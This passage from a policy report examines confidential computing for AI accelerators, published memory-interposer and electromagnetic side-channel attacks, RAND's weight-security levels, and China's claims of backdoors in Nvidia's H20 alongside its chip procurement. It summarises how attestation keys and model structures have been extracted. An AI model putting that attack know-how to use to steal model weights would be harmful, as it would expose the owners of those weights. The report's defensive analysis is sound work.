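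AMD's wording seems to cover the links between TPUs, but neither company has explained how the encryption works on them. This matters for large models because their data constantly crosses those links.

Google has left a striking amount unpublished for a security product. Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security* found no price, release date, pod size, named customer or details of attestation. The lack of attestation details is the most serious omission because attestation is how a customer confirms that the protection is on. Without those details, a government can't tell whether it could check the machines itself or would have to accept Google's word.

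The system had not shipped by mid-November. TechRadar reported that Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page listed it as "Coming soon" and that Google's documentation still said customers could not attach TPUs to confidential virtual machines. The trade site ServeTheHome linked the design to Google's 2027 schedule for approving new hardware. No outside researcher has published a test of the system.

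The best guide to how the confidential TPU may work is Private AI Compute, a Google service that has handled sensitive requests from phones since November 2025. It runs ordinary processing in AMD's confidential virtual machines and runs the model on what Google calls a hardened TPU platform. Each server must pass attestation before other servers exchange data with it, and administrators cannot open a command line on any of them, according to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025). Google added the necessary security features to its TPU hardware with Trillium, the sixth generation.

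NCC Group spent 100 person-days on a paid review of Private AI Compute. The review did not cover the underlying AMD platform. It found several flaws that it rated low risk, and it judged that the system gave users strong protection against a rogue Google employee. The system did not protect them against Google itself, a limit that Anderson and colleagues state directly. A central Google service checks the attestation reports and issues the tokens that servers use to recognise each other, so the company as a whole could approve a modified server that copied users' data.

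A closed government site could not use Google's central service. It would need its own computer to check the reports, and staff would have to carry in the manufacturers' certificates and the expected measurements by hand. They would have to repeat this after each software update, because updates change the measurements. But if the site's own security officers did the checking, they would be less dependent on Google than phone users are.

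### Why Google chose AMD hosts

Google has not said why it did not use its own Axion processors, but the reason is probably its experience with protected software on x86. AMD's SEV already protects Google's confidential virtual machines and several other products, and Google's security engineers have repeatedly examined the firmware of AMD's security processor. To use Axion instead, Google would have had to qualify new hardware and software for customers who are buying the product for its track record.

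The original Axion design would also have been a poor starting point. It uses Arm's Neoverse V2 cores, and Arm did not add its own form of confidential computing to that family until the V3.

A side benefit of using an AMD host is that a second company vouches for part of the machine. If Google designed both the host and the accelerator and ran the data centre, a customer would have only Google's word for all three.

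Apple took this idea further in June 2026, when it extended Private Cloud Compute, its service for private AI requests, to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, attestation for any component that could leak users' data must rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple also keeps a permanent, cryptographically verifiable list of every Google machine in the service, and its devices accept only software that Apple has approved. The system combines Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan chip (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*). Apple did not choose TPUs for it, even though it built the models with Google's Gemini technology. Google had no confidential TPU to offer cloud customers at the time, so Apple's choice is little evidence about the TPU 8tx. A government could reasonably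 ask Google for the conditions Apple set.

### Nvidia's confidential GPUs

Nvidia introduced confidential computing with its Hopper generation, and its system is much better documented than Google's. The GPU starts in a confidential mode and produces its own attestation report, which the customer checks together with one from the Intel or AMD host. The GPU releases the session keys only after those checks succeed, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Blackwell also encrypts the NVLink connections between GPUs.

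Hopper did not encrypt those connections. A customer could use a group of GPUs confidentially only by reserving all the GPUs and links in the machine. Blackwell lets the operator divide a shared network into separate confidential groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs.

The customer still can't check everything. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) notes that attestation on the system it tested did not cover the software that manages the NVLink network or the tables that determine where data goes. Connections to other servers were also not yet part of the protected system. Only a model too large for eight GPUs would need those connections.

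Researchers disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts the GPU's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says it does, while *CloakLM* (2026) says the GPU only controls access to the memory and leaves the weights there unencrypted. The second account is more convincing because it is newer and gives a technical reason, namely that the GPU reads the weights so often that encrypting each access would slow it down too much. The first paper could not test the feature because no cloud company offered it yet. A cautious buyer should assume that the weights are unencrypted in the memory of both companies' chips.

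| | Google TPU 8tx | Nvidia Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Host memory | Encrypted by an AMD processor | Encrypted by an Intel or AMD processor |
| Host to accelerator | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Accelerator to accelerator | Apparently encrypted, method unpublished | Encrypted over NVLink |
| Accelerator's own memory | Isolated | Isolated, probably not encrypted |
| Customer's checks on the accelerator | Unpublished | Attestation covers the GPU but not all the network software |
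| Status in November 2026 | "Coming soon" | Already in use |

Nvidia is also ahead in delivery. In June 2026, Google itself began previewing confidential machines with a smaller Blackwell GPU, the RTX PRO 6000, in every region that has the ordinary version (Lugani and Narjala, 2026, *Verifiable, private AI*). Nvidia's Rubin system extends the protected area to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 host processors. A government that needs confidential accelerators before 2027 will therefore probably have to use Nvidia's.

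### Three attacks on the host's memory

Both designs depend on the host, which is physically vulnerable because its main memory is on removable modules that plug into the server's circuit board. In 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that use a small circuit, called an interposer, placed between a module and its socket.

Part of the problem is that when the processors encrypt the same data twice at the same memory address, the encrypted version is identical. An observer can't read the data directly but can see when a value repeats, and enough repetitions may reveal a secret. Intel and AMD chose this method because it is fast and needs no extra storage.

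| Attack | Servers tested | Cost of equipment | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD, with older DDR4 memory | About $50 | Read protected data on Intel and defeated attestation on AMD |
| WireTap | Intel, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Extracted a key that signs attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD, with current DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Extracted Intel attestation keys and secrets from AMD's protected machines |

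A team led by KU Leuven in Belgium built Battering RAM. Its interposer makes two memory addresses point to the same location, which lets an attacker reach data that the processor is supposed to isolate. The device behaves normally while the server starts, so it passes the checks that manufacturers had added against an earlier attack of the same type. WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes the memory traffic.

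These two attacks worked on an older generation of Intel servers. On 28 October 2025, the WireTap researchers and their colleagues published TEE.fail, an attack that works on DDR5, the faster memory in current servers. They used second-hand equipment that a hobbyist could buy, and took the keys from a fully updated Intel machine that had Intel's highest trust status.

The researchers also used those keys to bypass Nvidia's protection without breaking into a GPU. They ran AI jobs outside the protected environment while the checks still showed a properly protected Nvidia system. A customer who relied on those checks would have sent weights and prompts to an exposed machine.

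TEE.fail is directly relevant to the TPU 8tx because it describes an attack on AMD's Zen 5 processors, the same generation as the fifth-generation EPYC chips in Google's hosts. AMD had recently added a feature that stops software on the host from reading the encrypted contents of a confidential machine's memory. An interposer can still capture them because it taps the wires outside the processor. Google may have protected its hosts in undisclosed ways, and its custom circuit boards could make tampering harder, but it is up to Google to provide evidence of this.

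Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. This requirement would stop a thief with a few minutes in the room, but not the operator, who already has that control and whom confidential computing is supposed to keep out.

### The manufacturers' reply

The manufacturers do not dispute the results. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel (2025) said the same about its own processors.

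This reply is consistent with their technical documents, which excluded such attacks before anyone demonstrated them, but it fits less well with how companies sell the technology. Mark Lohmeyer, Google Cloud's head of AI infrastructure, said some customers will be able to put the TPU 8tx in their own data centres, and argued that it reduces the risk of physical operators reaching sensitive data even in other companies' buildings. That is true of an operator who has only an administrator's password, but much less true of one who is willing to open the server.

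Nvidia's confidential computing has a gap in its protection against physical attacks. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Nvidia's design assumes that an attacker may have physical access to the host and its memory, and excludes only more sophisticated attacks such as opening the chip's package. But Nvidia relies on Intel or AMD to protect the host, and their threat models exclude physical attacks altogether.

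### Stolen keys and attempted fixes

Stealing an attestation key does more damage than reading part of a server's memory. The thief can use the key to sign reports for a machine with no protection at all, and an owner who trusts those reports will send that machine the key that decrypts all the model's weights. The thief doesn't need access to the guarded server and could get the attestation key by taking apart a genuine processor bought second-hand, provided the owner could be persuaded to connect to the thief's machine. An air gap makes this much harder, because the thief would first have to get that machine onto the closed network.

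Intelligence agencies might not need to steal anything if a manufacturer cooperates. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that nothing in the design of attestation prevents a manufacturer from secretly issuing valid reports for a spy agency's machine. The agency could then get that machine into a network that trusts the manufacturer, though it could not necessarily read jobs already running elsewhere. There is no public evidence that this has happened. An American agency that uses American chips has little reason to worry about it, but a foreign government that uses them might.

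Owners can protect themselves by checking where a machine is and who runs it, as well as whether its processor is genuine. Apple does this with a list of approved machines that excludes strangers' processors. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes a way to tie a confidential virtual machine to a known data centre, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that the organisation responsible for a machine endorse it in addition to the chipmaker. These measures prevent a machine elsewhere from passing as an approved one, but they don't stop someone from using an interposer on an approved machine, so they still depend on physical security at the approved site.

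To fix the underlying flaw, Intel and AMD would need to change the encryption circuits in future processors. Intel's original SGX for personal computers resisted these attacks because its encryption changed every time the processor wrote to memory. It had to keep track of every change, but it protected only a small area, typically 128 megabytes. Protecting the hundreds of gigabytes in an AI server this way would slow the server and use up some of its memory. Until the processors change, keeping the most valuable secrets out of removable memory would help.

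Physical access isn't always necessary. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. AMD derives the attestation keys for each firmware version from this secret, so anyone who has it can forge a report that an old machine is fully up to date. AMD can't change the secret because it is fixed in the chip. Milan is two generations older than the hosts in the TPU 8tx, so the result does not show that Google's system is vulnerable, but it suggests that a government should ask how it could exclude a particular processor, or a whole generation, after such a discovery.

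### Listening to the accelerator

An attacker may also extract information without connecting to the machine. Any chip gives off faint electromagnetic signals as its circuits switch, in a pattern that depends on the work it is doing. In 2019, researchers used such signals to reconstruct small neural networks running on simple microcontrollers.

TPUXtract, published by a team at North Carolina State University in December 2024, applied the method to Google's Edge TPU, a small chip for cameras and other devices. The researchers placed a probe near the chip and recorded its emissions while it ran image-recognition models. They worked out each model's structure one layer at a time by comparing the recording with the signals from likely candidates for each layer. They identified the type and size of the layers with 99.91 per cent accuracy.

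They didn't recover the weights. The structure would help a competitor train a similar model, but the competitor would still need data and computing power. The designs of many large models are also public or fairly easy to guess. For a government, losing the weights or the prompts would be much worse.

Later work came closer to recovering a model's weights. In BarraCUDA, presented in 2025, European researchers used electromagnetic measurements to extract parameters from models on Nvidia's Jetson modules, small GPU computers for robots and similar machines. They needed to take a very large number of measurements on a chip they could run as they wished.

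These results apply only weakly to a classified rack. The Edge TPU shares a name with Google's data-centre chips but is far smaller and has a different design. A data-centre TPU sits under a metal cooling plate, surrounded by other chips that also emit signals, and each model runs across many TPUs. No one has publicly recovered a frontier model this way, but it would be unwise to rule it out for an attacker with months to work on the problem.

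### A curious operator and a hostile state

Confidential computing is most useful against people who run the machine but don't want to be caught taking it apart. It could let an intelligence agency keep its prompts from the cleared employees of a cloud company, or keep one compartment's data from another compartment's administrators. It could also protect an AI company's model weights from its customers. When OpenAI gave Los Alamos a copy of o3, the company depended on the laboratory's staff and security to stop anyone from copying the model again. Hackers who took over the hypervisor would find the memory encrypted.

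A state that holds the hardware is in a much stronger position because it can order the staff to cooperate, keep the machine for months and damage several copies while learning how to open one. The host's memory is the obvious first target because the published attacks already work there. Opening an accelerator's package to read high-bandwidth memory while the chip runs would be far harder, and no one has publicly demonstrated it on a modern AI chip. The memory clears when it loses power, so stealing the rack alone would not yield the weights.

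The protection still has some value in this case, because the state has to mount a deliberate operation, with specialists and some risk of discovery, instead of just copying a file. But a supplier that sends its best model abroad, for example to a data centre in the Gulf, should not treat the protection as a substitute for trust in the host government. Location verification, which confirms that a chip is where its licence says it should be, wouldn't help because the chip would be in the right place.

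### Guards, seals and shielding

Physical security therefore has to protect against the attacks that the chips don't. *TEE Anchor* notes that a tightly guarded data centre resists interposers better, because they have to be installed directly on the machine. Guards and cameras limit who can get to a server, and requiring two people to be present whenever someone opens one makes it harder for an insider to act alone.

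Repairs are the weak point, because a technician replacing a failed memory module has an ordinary reason to shut down the server and open it. A careful site would take spare modules from sealed stock, photograph the sockets before and after the work, and investigate any unexplained restart. These precautions cost little compared with an AI rack.

Tamper-evident enclosures show that someone has been inside. The simplest are numbered seals across a door or a screw, which are useful only if someone regularly checks them against a reliable record of the numbers. A team at Los Alamos spent years testing commercial seals and found that a practised person could defeat most of them quickly with simple tools. Seals work better when combined with cameras.

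Banks and governments keep encryption keys in hardware security modules, small computers surrounded by sensors or a fine wire mesh. If someone drills through the mesh, the module erases its keys. This would work very well against interposers, but it is difficult to wrap a mesh around a liquid-cooled rack that draws 120 kilowatts and needs frequent repairs. It would be more realistic to keep the keys for the weights in such a module and have a sensor on the rack signal it to stop releasing them if it detects tampering. The sensor would also have to cut power to the accelerators, because withholding the keys would not protect weights already loaded.

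Shielding limits the stray signals that specialists already check for at a SCIF, work that governments call TEMPEST. A facility can line a room or cabinet with metal, filter its power lines, and keep sensitive equipment away from areas the public can reach. These measures make it much harder to pick up signals from the street or the next office. They don't stop someone inside the room from holding a probe against the chip, which is closer to the attack described in TPUXtract.

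All three measures depend on the loyalty of whoever runs the site. In an American Secret facility, the guards work for the government that owns the data. If the host state is the attacker, it employs the guards and can replace the seals and switch off the cameras.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop. The budgets below are RAND's rough limits for a single operation.

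| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur working for a few days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A capable professional working for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal group or a malicious insider | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state cyber organisation in a standard operation | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | One of the most capable states, treating the theft as a top priority | Up to $1 billion |

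The equipment for TEE.fail would fit within the smallest of these budgets. The attacker also needs expertise, control of the server and time alone with it, so the low price does not mean an amateur could steal a government's model. Because cost is little obstacle to such an attack, nearly all the protection comes from controlling access to the server.

RAND recommended confidential computing as one of several urgent measures, along with reducing the number of people and systems with access to the weights and testing defences with outside experts. A product such as the TPU 8tx could help a site reach SL3 because it removes much of an administrator's power. It isn't enough by itself, because insiders who are allowed to repair servers or who can change the software the owner trusts would remain a danger.

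SL4 requires a site to withstand a professional state operation, which might combine hacking, a recruited employee and an altered spare part. An air-gapped American facility with strict repair rules has a reasonable chance of doing so, and confidential computing would give it another layer of protection if one of its other defences failed. A commercial data centre that relies mainly on the chips' protection would have a much weaker case for meeting SL4.

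RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would take years of development and help from national security agencies. The attacks since then support that judgement. For a rack in another country, the level required depends heavily on the host. If the host is one of the most capable cyber powers and badly wants the weights, the owner would need SL5 protection inside a building that the attacker controls. Neither the TPU 8tx nor Nvidia's confidential GPUs comes close to providing that.

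## China's backdoor inquiry into Nvidia and its removal of foreign chips from state data centres

In July 2025 China questioned Nvidia about hidden controls in its chips, and within months it had reportedly begun removing foreign accelerators from state-funded data centres. Confidential computing is meant to protect a model's owner from whoever holds the machine, but a government that buys accelerators from a rival country holds the machine itself and worries about the manufacturer.

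### The summons and Nvidia's denial

The inquiry concerned the H20, a GPU that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The US government stopped its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia and demanded that it explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip, Fortune (2025) reported. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal protections. The CAC said it was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely.

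The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) cited calls by some US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, according to the official account in China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). It also said that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature. The CAC's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), did not point to any suspicious code, network traffic or circuit in the H20 itself.

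Lawmakers had indeed made such calls. DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* noted that Senator Tom Cotton had proposed a bill in May to require location checks on restricted AI chips. But the bill is weak evidence that the chips already had this feature, and if anything suggests that its sponsors thought they lacked it. Still, a secret arrangement between Nvidia and an intelligence agency would not show up in a public bill, so the bill can't settle whether the chips have a backdoor.

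Ten days earlier, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that some foreign chips and devices might contain backdoors that their manufacturers could activate with special signals. It recommended Chinese-controlled chips and operating systems for people in key confidential posts.

Under Chinese law a summons is not usually a penalty, but it can lead to a formal cybersecurity review. The American memory maker Micron failed such a review in May 2023, less than two months after the review began. Operators of critical infrastructure, mainly government agencies and state-owned companies, then had to stop buying Micron's products, and many private firms also became wary of them. Geopolitechs wrote that Nvidia could face the same outcome if Washington kept pushing for location checks.

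Nvidia replied on the day of the summons that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a means of remote access or control. Nvidia's longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argued that nobody should build such controls, because a hacker who discovered one could use it too. It cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip the NSA promoted in 1993, to which the American government would have kept a spare key. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the spare key made people distrust it.

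Nvidia aimed the statement at Washington as much as Beijing, since it attacked American proposals for remote off-switches. The company has a strong commercial reason to keep backdoors out of its chips, because one proven case would frighten customers everywhere. But it would also have good reason to deny a backdoor that existed. Nvidia's promises also cannot bind the American government, which might later order the company to add a control and keep it secret.

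### What a backdoor or shut-off needs

A backdoor needs a hidden function and a trigger. One meant to steal data or receive commands also needs a channel to the outside.

The function could be built into the circuits as a hardware trojan, but it would be easier to put in firmware. A GPU contains small control processors that start it and manage its speed and power, and a few extra instructions could make them slow the chip or prevent it from starting. Because the GPU accepts only firmware signed by Nvidia, the most likely culprits would be Nvidia, a government able to compel it, or someone who had stolen its signing key.

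Nvidia has built something similar. In 2021 it sold a graphics card, the RTX 3060, that roughly halved its own speed when it detected the calculations used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. No outside command was needed. Nvidia announced the limit in advance and wanted it to keep the cards available for gamers. Within weeks, the company accidentally released a driver that removed the limit, which lends some support to its view that such controls are fragile.

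Other triggers include a date, a network message, a rare number in the data, and the absence of an expected message. An air gap stops only some of these triggers.

| What the hidden function does | What sets it off | Effect of an air gap |
|---|---|---|
| Shuts the chip down on command | A message from outside | Blocks the message, unless staff carry it in with an update |
| Shuts the chip down at a chosen time | A clock or a counter in the machine | None |
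| Shuts the chip down if a licence lapses | The absence of a renewal message | Makes a shutdown more likely, because no renewal can arrive over the network |
| Corrupts results | A rare pattern in the data | Little, if the attacker can get the pattern into files that staff bring in |
| Copies secrets out | Any of the above | Blocks the network route, so the attacker needs an insider or a radio signal |

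On a connected site, stolen data would have to leave through the host processor, the network card or the management controller, and the owner could watch for unexpected traffic. Smaller thefts would be harder to notice. At 1,000 bytes a second, slow enough to hide in a busy network, it would take a fraction of a second to send a 32-byte encryption key but more than three years to send 100 gigabytes of model weights.

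Sabotage can work without a connection to the outside. The Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant that had no internet connection. It probably arrived on USB drives, searched for the industrial controllers it was built to attack, and changed the centrifuges' speed without outside commands.

### Why neither side can settle the claim

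Nobody had publicly shown a backdoor in the H20 by early December 2026. The CAC could strengthen its case by publishing firmware or recorded network traffic for other engineers to examine. It may have kept such evidence secret to protect its methods, but outsiders have no reason to assume that it has any.

Nvidia can't prove that the H20 has no backdoor. Chinese engineers face the same limits as anyone looking for a hardware trojan. They could test the chip for months without producing the input that activates one, and they would need Nvidia's layout file to check the circuits. A full inspection of the firmware would cover only that version, and the next update could be different.

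Britain had the same difficulty with Huawei. From 2010 a centre in Oxfordshire, paid for by Huawei and overseen partly by British intelligence, examined the company's telecoms equipment. In 2019 its oversight board reported serious flaws in Huawei's engineering and said it could give only limited assurance about the risk. British officials did not think the Chinese state had planted the flaws. The government still decided in 2020 to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks, mainly because new American sanctions had made the company's supply of chips unreliable.

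China's specific accusation against the H20 is therefore unsupported, but its general worry is reasonable. The United States has legal power over Nvidia, US officials have reportedly hidden trackers in some server shipments, and members of Congress want location checks in the chips. American agencies would also keep Huawei accelerators out of a classified facility, even without proof of a backdoor. The danger also depends on what the chip is used for, since a sudden shutdown could do far more harm at an air-defence command than at a chatbot company, which would lose money.

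### The order to state-funded data centres

Chinese officials at first drew a similar distinction. In the weeks before 12 August 2025, they sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, worded most strongly for government and national-security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

The Jakarta Post's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025) carried a Reuters report of 5 November, based on two unnamed sources, that China had since taken the much broader step of requiring new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese-made AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. The authorities would decide case by case on projects further along.

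The guidance covers Nvidia's H20 and the more powerful H200 and B200. American rules barred the H200 and B200 from China at the time, but buyers could easily find them on the grey market. AMD and Intel also sell data-centre chips to China and would lose business. The guidance halted one private company's project in a north-western province before construction began. The company had received state money for the site and planned to use Nvidia chips there.

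The guidance could affect a very large number of data centres. Reuters found that Chinese AI data centres had drawn more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021, and most of the country's data centres have received some public money. But the sources did not say which regulators had issued the guidance and did not know whether it applied nationwide. The regulators that Reuters contacted did not comment.

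The reported test also looks more like industrial policy than security policy. A backdoor would be just as dangerous in a finished data centre as in one 20 per cent built, but removing chips early in construction is cheaper and gives Huawei and its Chinese competitors new orders. The guidance did not distinguish between data centres that hold state secrets and those that run shopping websites. Beijing may well have had both aims, since domestic chips would reduce its exposure to American sanctions and to any hidden function.

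Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (November 2026) reported that the national supercomputing centre in Jinan was still acquiring Nvidia products. This does not necessarily breach the guidance, which concerned new projects.

### Beijing's partial approval of the H200

Beijing gave private companies more room to buy foreign chips. After Washington agreed in late 2025 to license H200 exports, Beijing approved a first batch of several hundred thousand chips, worth about $10 billion, in January 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *China Approves Purchases of Nvidia’s H200 Chip, Easing Tension With U.S*. Buyers had to show that they needed the chips for purposes such as advanced research. Officials also required them to use Chinese chips for some training and for most inference (running a trained model).

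These approvals did not quickly lead to deliveries. In June, The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military* reported that the authorities were still blocking purchases by AI companies. In July, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of chips if they stated how many they wanted and why. The total might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of training chips without giving up its goal of self-sufficiency.

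Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress that month that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. The US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

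By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, two people told Reuters. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. The account, in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's figures. On 17 November the company reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China for the quarter. Spread over 600,000 chips, that is only $4,000 each, far below any plausible price. Either the stockpile was smaller than the sources believed or Nvidia had not counted most of it as sales to China in that quarter.

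Nvidia also announced that it had stopped shipping these products to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Chinese companies have meanwhile ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, which are weaker and comply with the American rules.

The H200 approvals weaken the security case against the H20. Both chips belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, so a hidden function in one could easily exist in the other. If the CAC had found a serious backdoor in the H20, it would be odd for Beijing to let its best AI companies train models on a faster version. The policy makes more sense if officials see Nvidia's chips as an uncertain risk, acceptable for private companies training models but not for government offices.

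### How well Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's

How much China loses by excluding foreign chips depends on what Chinese chips can do, and Huawei's Ascend line is the main substitute. On 1 December 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that these chips were already handling substantial traffic from real users.

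DeepSeek also released two hours of operating data for the Ascend and an unnamed competing chip. HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入* says the industry generally believes the unnamed chip is Nvidia's B200 or GB200.

| | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Unnamed competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait for the first token | 277 milliseconds | 205 milliseconds |
| Output to each user | About 138 tokens a second | About 239 tokens a second |
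| Revenue per chip per hour, at off-peak prices | About 118 yuan | About 318 yuan |

A user would hardly notice the longer wait, and 138 tokens a second is much faster than anyone can read. The last row matters more to a data-centre owner. At the same prices, an Ascend earned about 37 per cent as much as its competitor, so DeepSeek would need about 2.7 Ascends to match one competing chip. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* rightly points out that this doesn't show which chip is cheaper to use, because DeepSeek did not disclose prices, electricity or maintenance.

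The test conditions were also favourable. Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens of input, but the system had already processed 97.2 per cent of that text and stored the results, leaving only about 2,700 new tokens to process per request. An agency whose analysts load fresh documents all day would get slower answers. Still, the test used a large commercial service, and DeepSeek has made its code free for others to use. A state data centre can now run a good Chinese model on Chinese chips without first spending months adapting the software.

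Training new models is harder, and China has much less computing power for it. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). In November 2026 Epoch AI put this at about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Horinger uses older Ascend chips, the 910B and 910C, which need a lot of electricity for the computing they do. Its computers draw an estimated 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing power. A rack of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips draws about 1.7 kilowatts per GPU, and each of those GPUs has more than twice the AI computing power of an H100. China has plenty of electricity, so this inefficiency is less of a problem than Huawei's limited chip production.

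High-bandwidth memory currently limits that number. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine times over the same period. Huawei also has to use 5- to 7-nanometre-class manufacturing processes, because American controls keep newer equipment out of China.

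Excluding foreign chips therefore does little harm to ordinary government work in China but much more to the development of frontier AI. A ministry that needs a few thousand chips to search documents can use Ascends. A laboratory that wants to train a model to rival the best American ones needs far more chips and has to compete for them with other Chinese buyers. The Council on Foreign Relations has argued that China's own factories could not supply as much AI computing power as three million H200s until at least 2028 or 2029. It was arguing for American export controls, but the same figures show what Beijing gives up when it leaves H200s in Hong Kong.

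The shortage has raised prices. CNA reported that by the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s sold for more than six million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier.

### What Chinese military buyers asked for

Procurement records of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, show that many of its units did not avoid Nvidia's chips. The PLA should have been the first to avoid them if Chinese officials believed the chips were dangerous in sensitive places.

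For *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the business-intelligence firm WireScreen examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records from 2019 to 2025. WireScreen found that more than 540 named a particular accelerator. Nvidia's A100 appeared in 177 records, the most of any model, even though Washington had banned its sale to China in 2022. The H100 appeared in 58. The buyers came from every major branch, and one cyber unit wanted A100-class servers that could run a password-cracking program.

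Some units asked for Nvidia GPUs inside servers from the Chinese makers Sugon or Inspur, so that the purchase would look domestic. An inspector who checked only the server's brand would miss the American chip. The order to remove foreign chips from state-funded data centres could miss such servers too, unless inspectors open them.

WireScreen sells data on Chinese companies, and its announcement stresses the most dramatic findings. Thubron writes in *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* that the records do not prove that every attempted purchase succeeded, and that many concerned a single server with eight GPUs.

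*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes similar requests. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory sought 16 H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared signatures. Another request, from July 2025, was for a server with H20s, the chip over which the CAC summoned Nvidia that month. However, many of the documents also required Chinese technology, and McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot judge how widely the PLA uses American chips.

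Military-linked universities kept buying Nvidia chips after the guidance of November 2025. Reuters found that Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an bought two H200s in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan ($123,000), as reported in The Straits Times' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. The university works on missiles and military aircraft and has been on an American trade blacklist since 2001. The chips were for its management school, which has no obvious link to weapons research. But its cybersecurity school had also rented access to servers with H200s, and another institute had rented A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow.

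Nvidia dismisses the idea that China's military would depend on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs". The quantities in most records do look tiny compared with Horinger, but a laboratory can adapt an existing open model with a single eight-GPU server. The requests suggest that researchers valued Nvidia's software and speed enough to accept any risk they saw.

They do not prove that the backdoor warning was insincere. A university department that needs results may ignore the advice of the security services, as departments do in other countries. A foreign spy would also gain much less from an offline server used for simulations than from a chip on a command network.

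When these institutions buy chips outside official channels, the supply route may be riskier than the chips themselves. Northwestern Polytechnical bought its H200s from a little-known Chinese company, and the records contained little information about where such chips came from. Each extra reseller adds a point at which someone could alter a server or hide a tracker in it. Governments are known to have interfered with equipment during delivery, while the backdoor in the H20 remains an allegation.

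## Chip smuggling and the Chip Security Act

In 2026 American prosecutors in a case about $2.5 billion of AI servers described one way restricted Nvidia chips enter China. That case and a scandal over Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, helped advance the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check that exported AI chips have not been diverted to China. By early December Congress was close to passing the bill.

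### The Supermicro case

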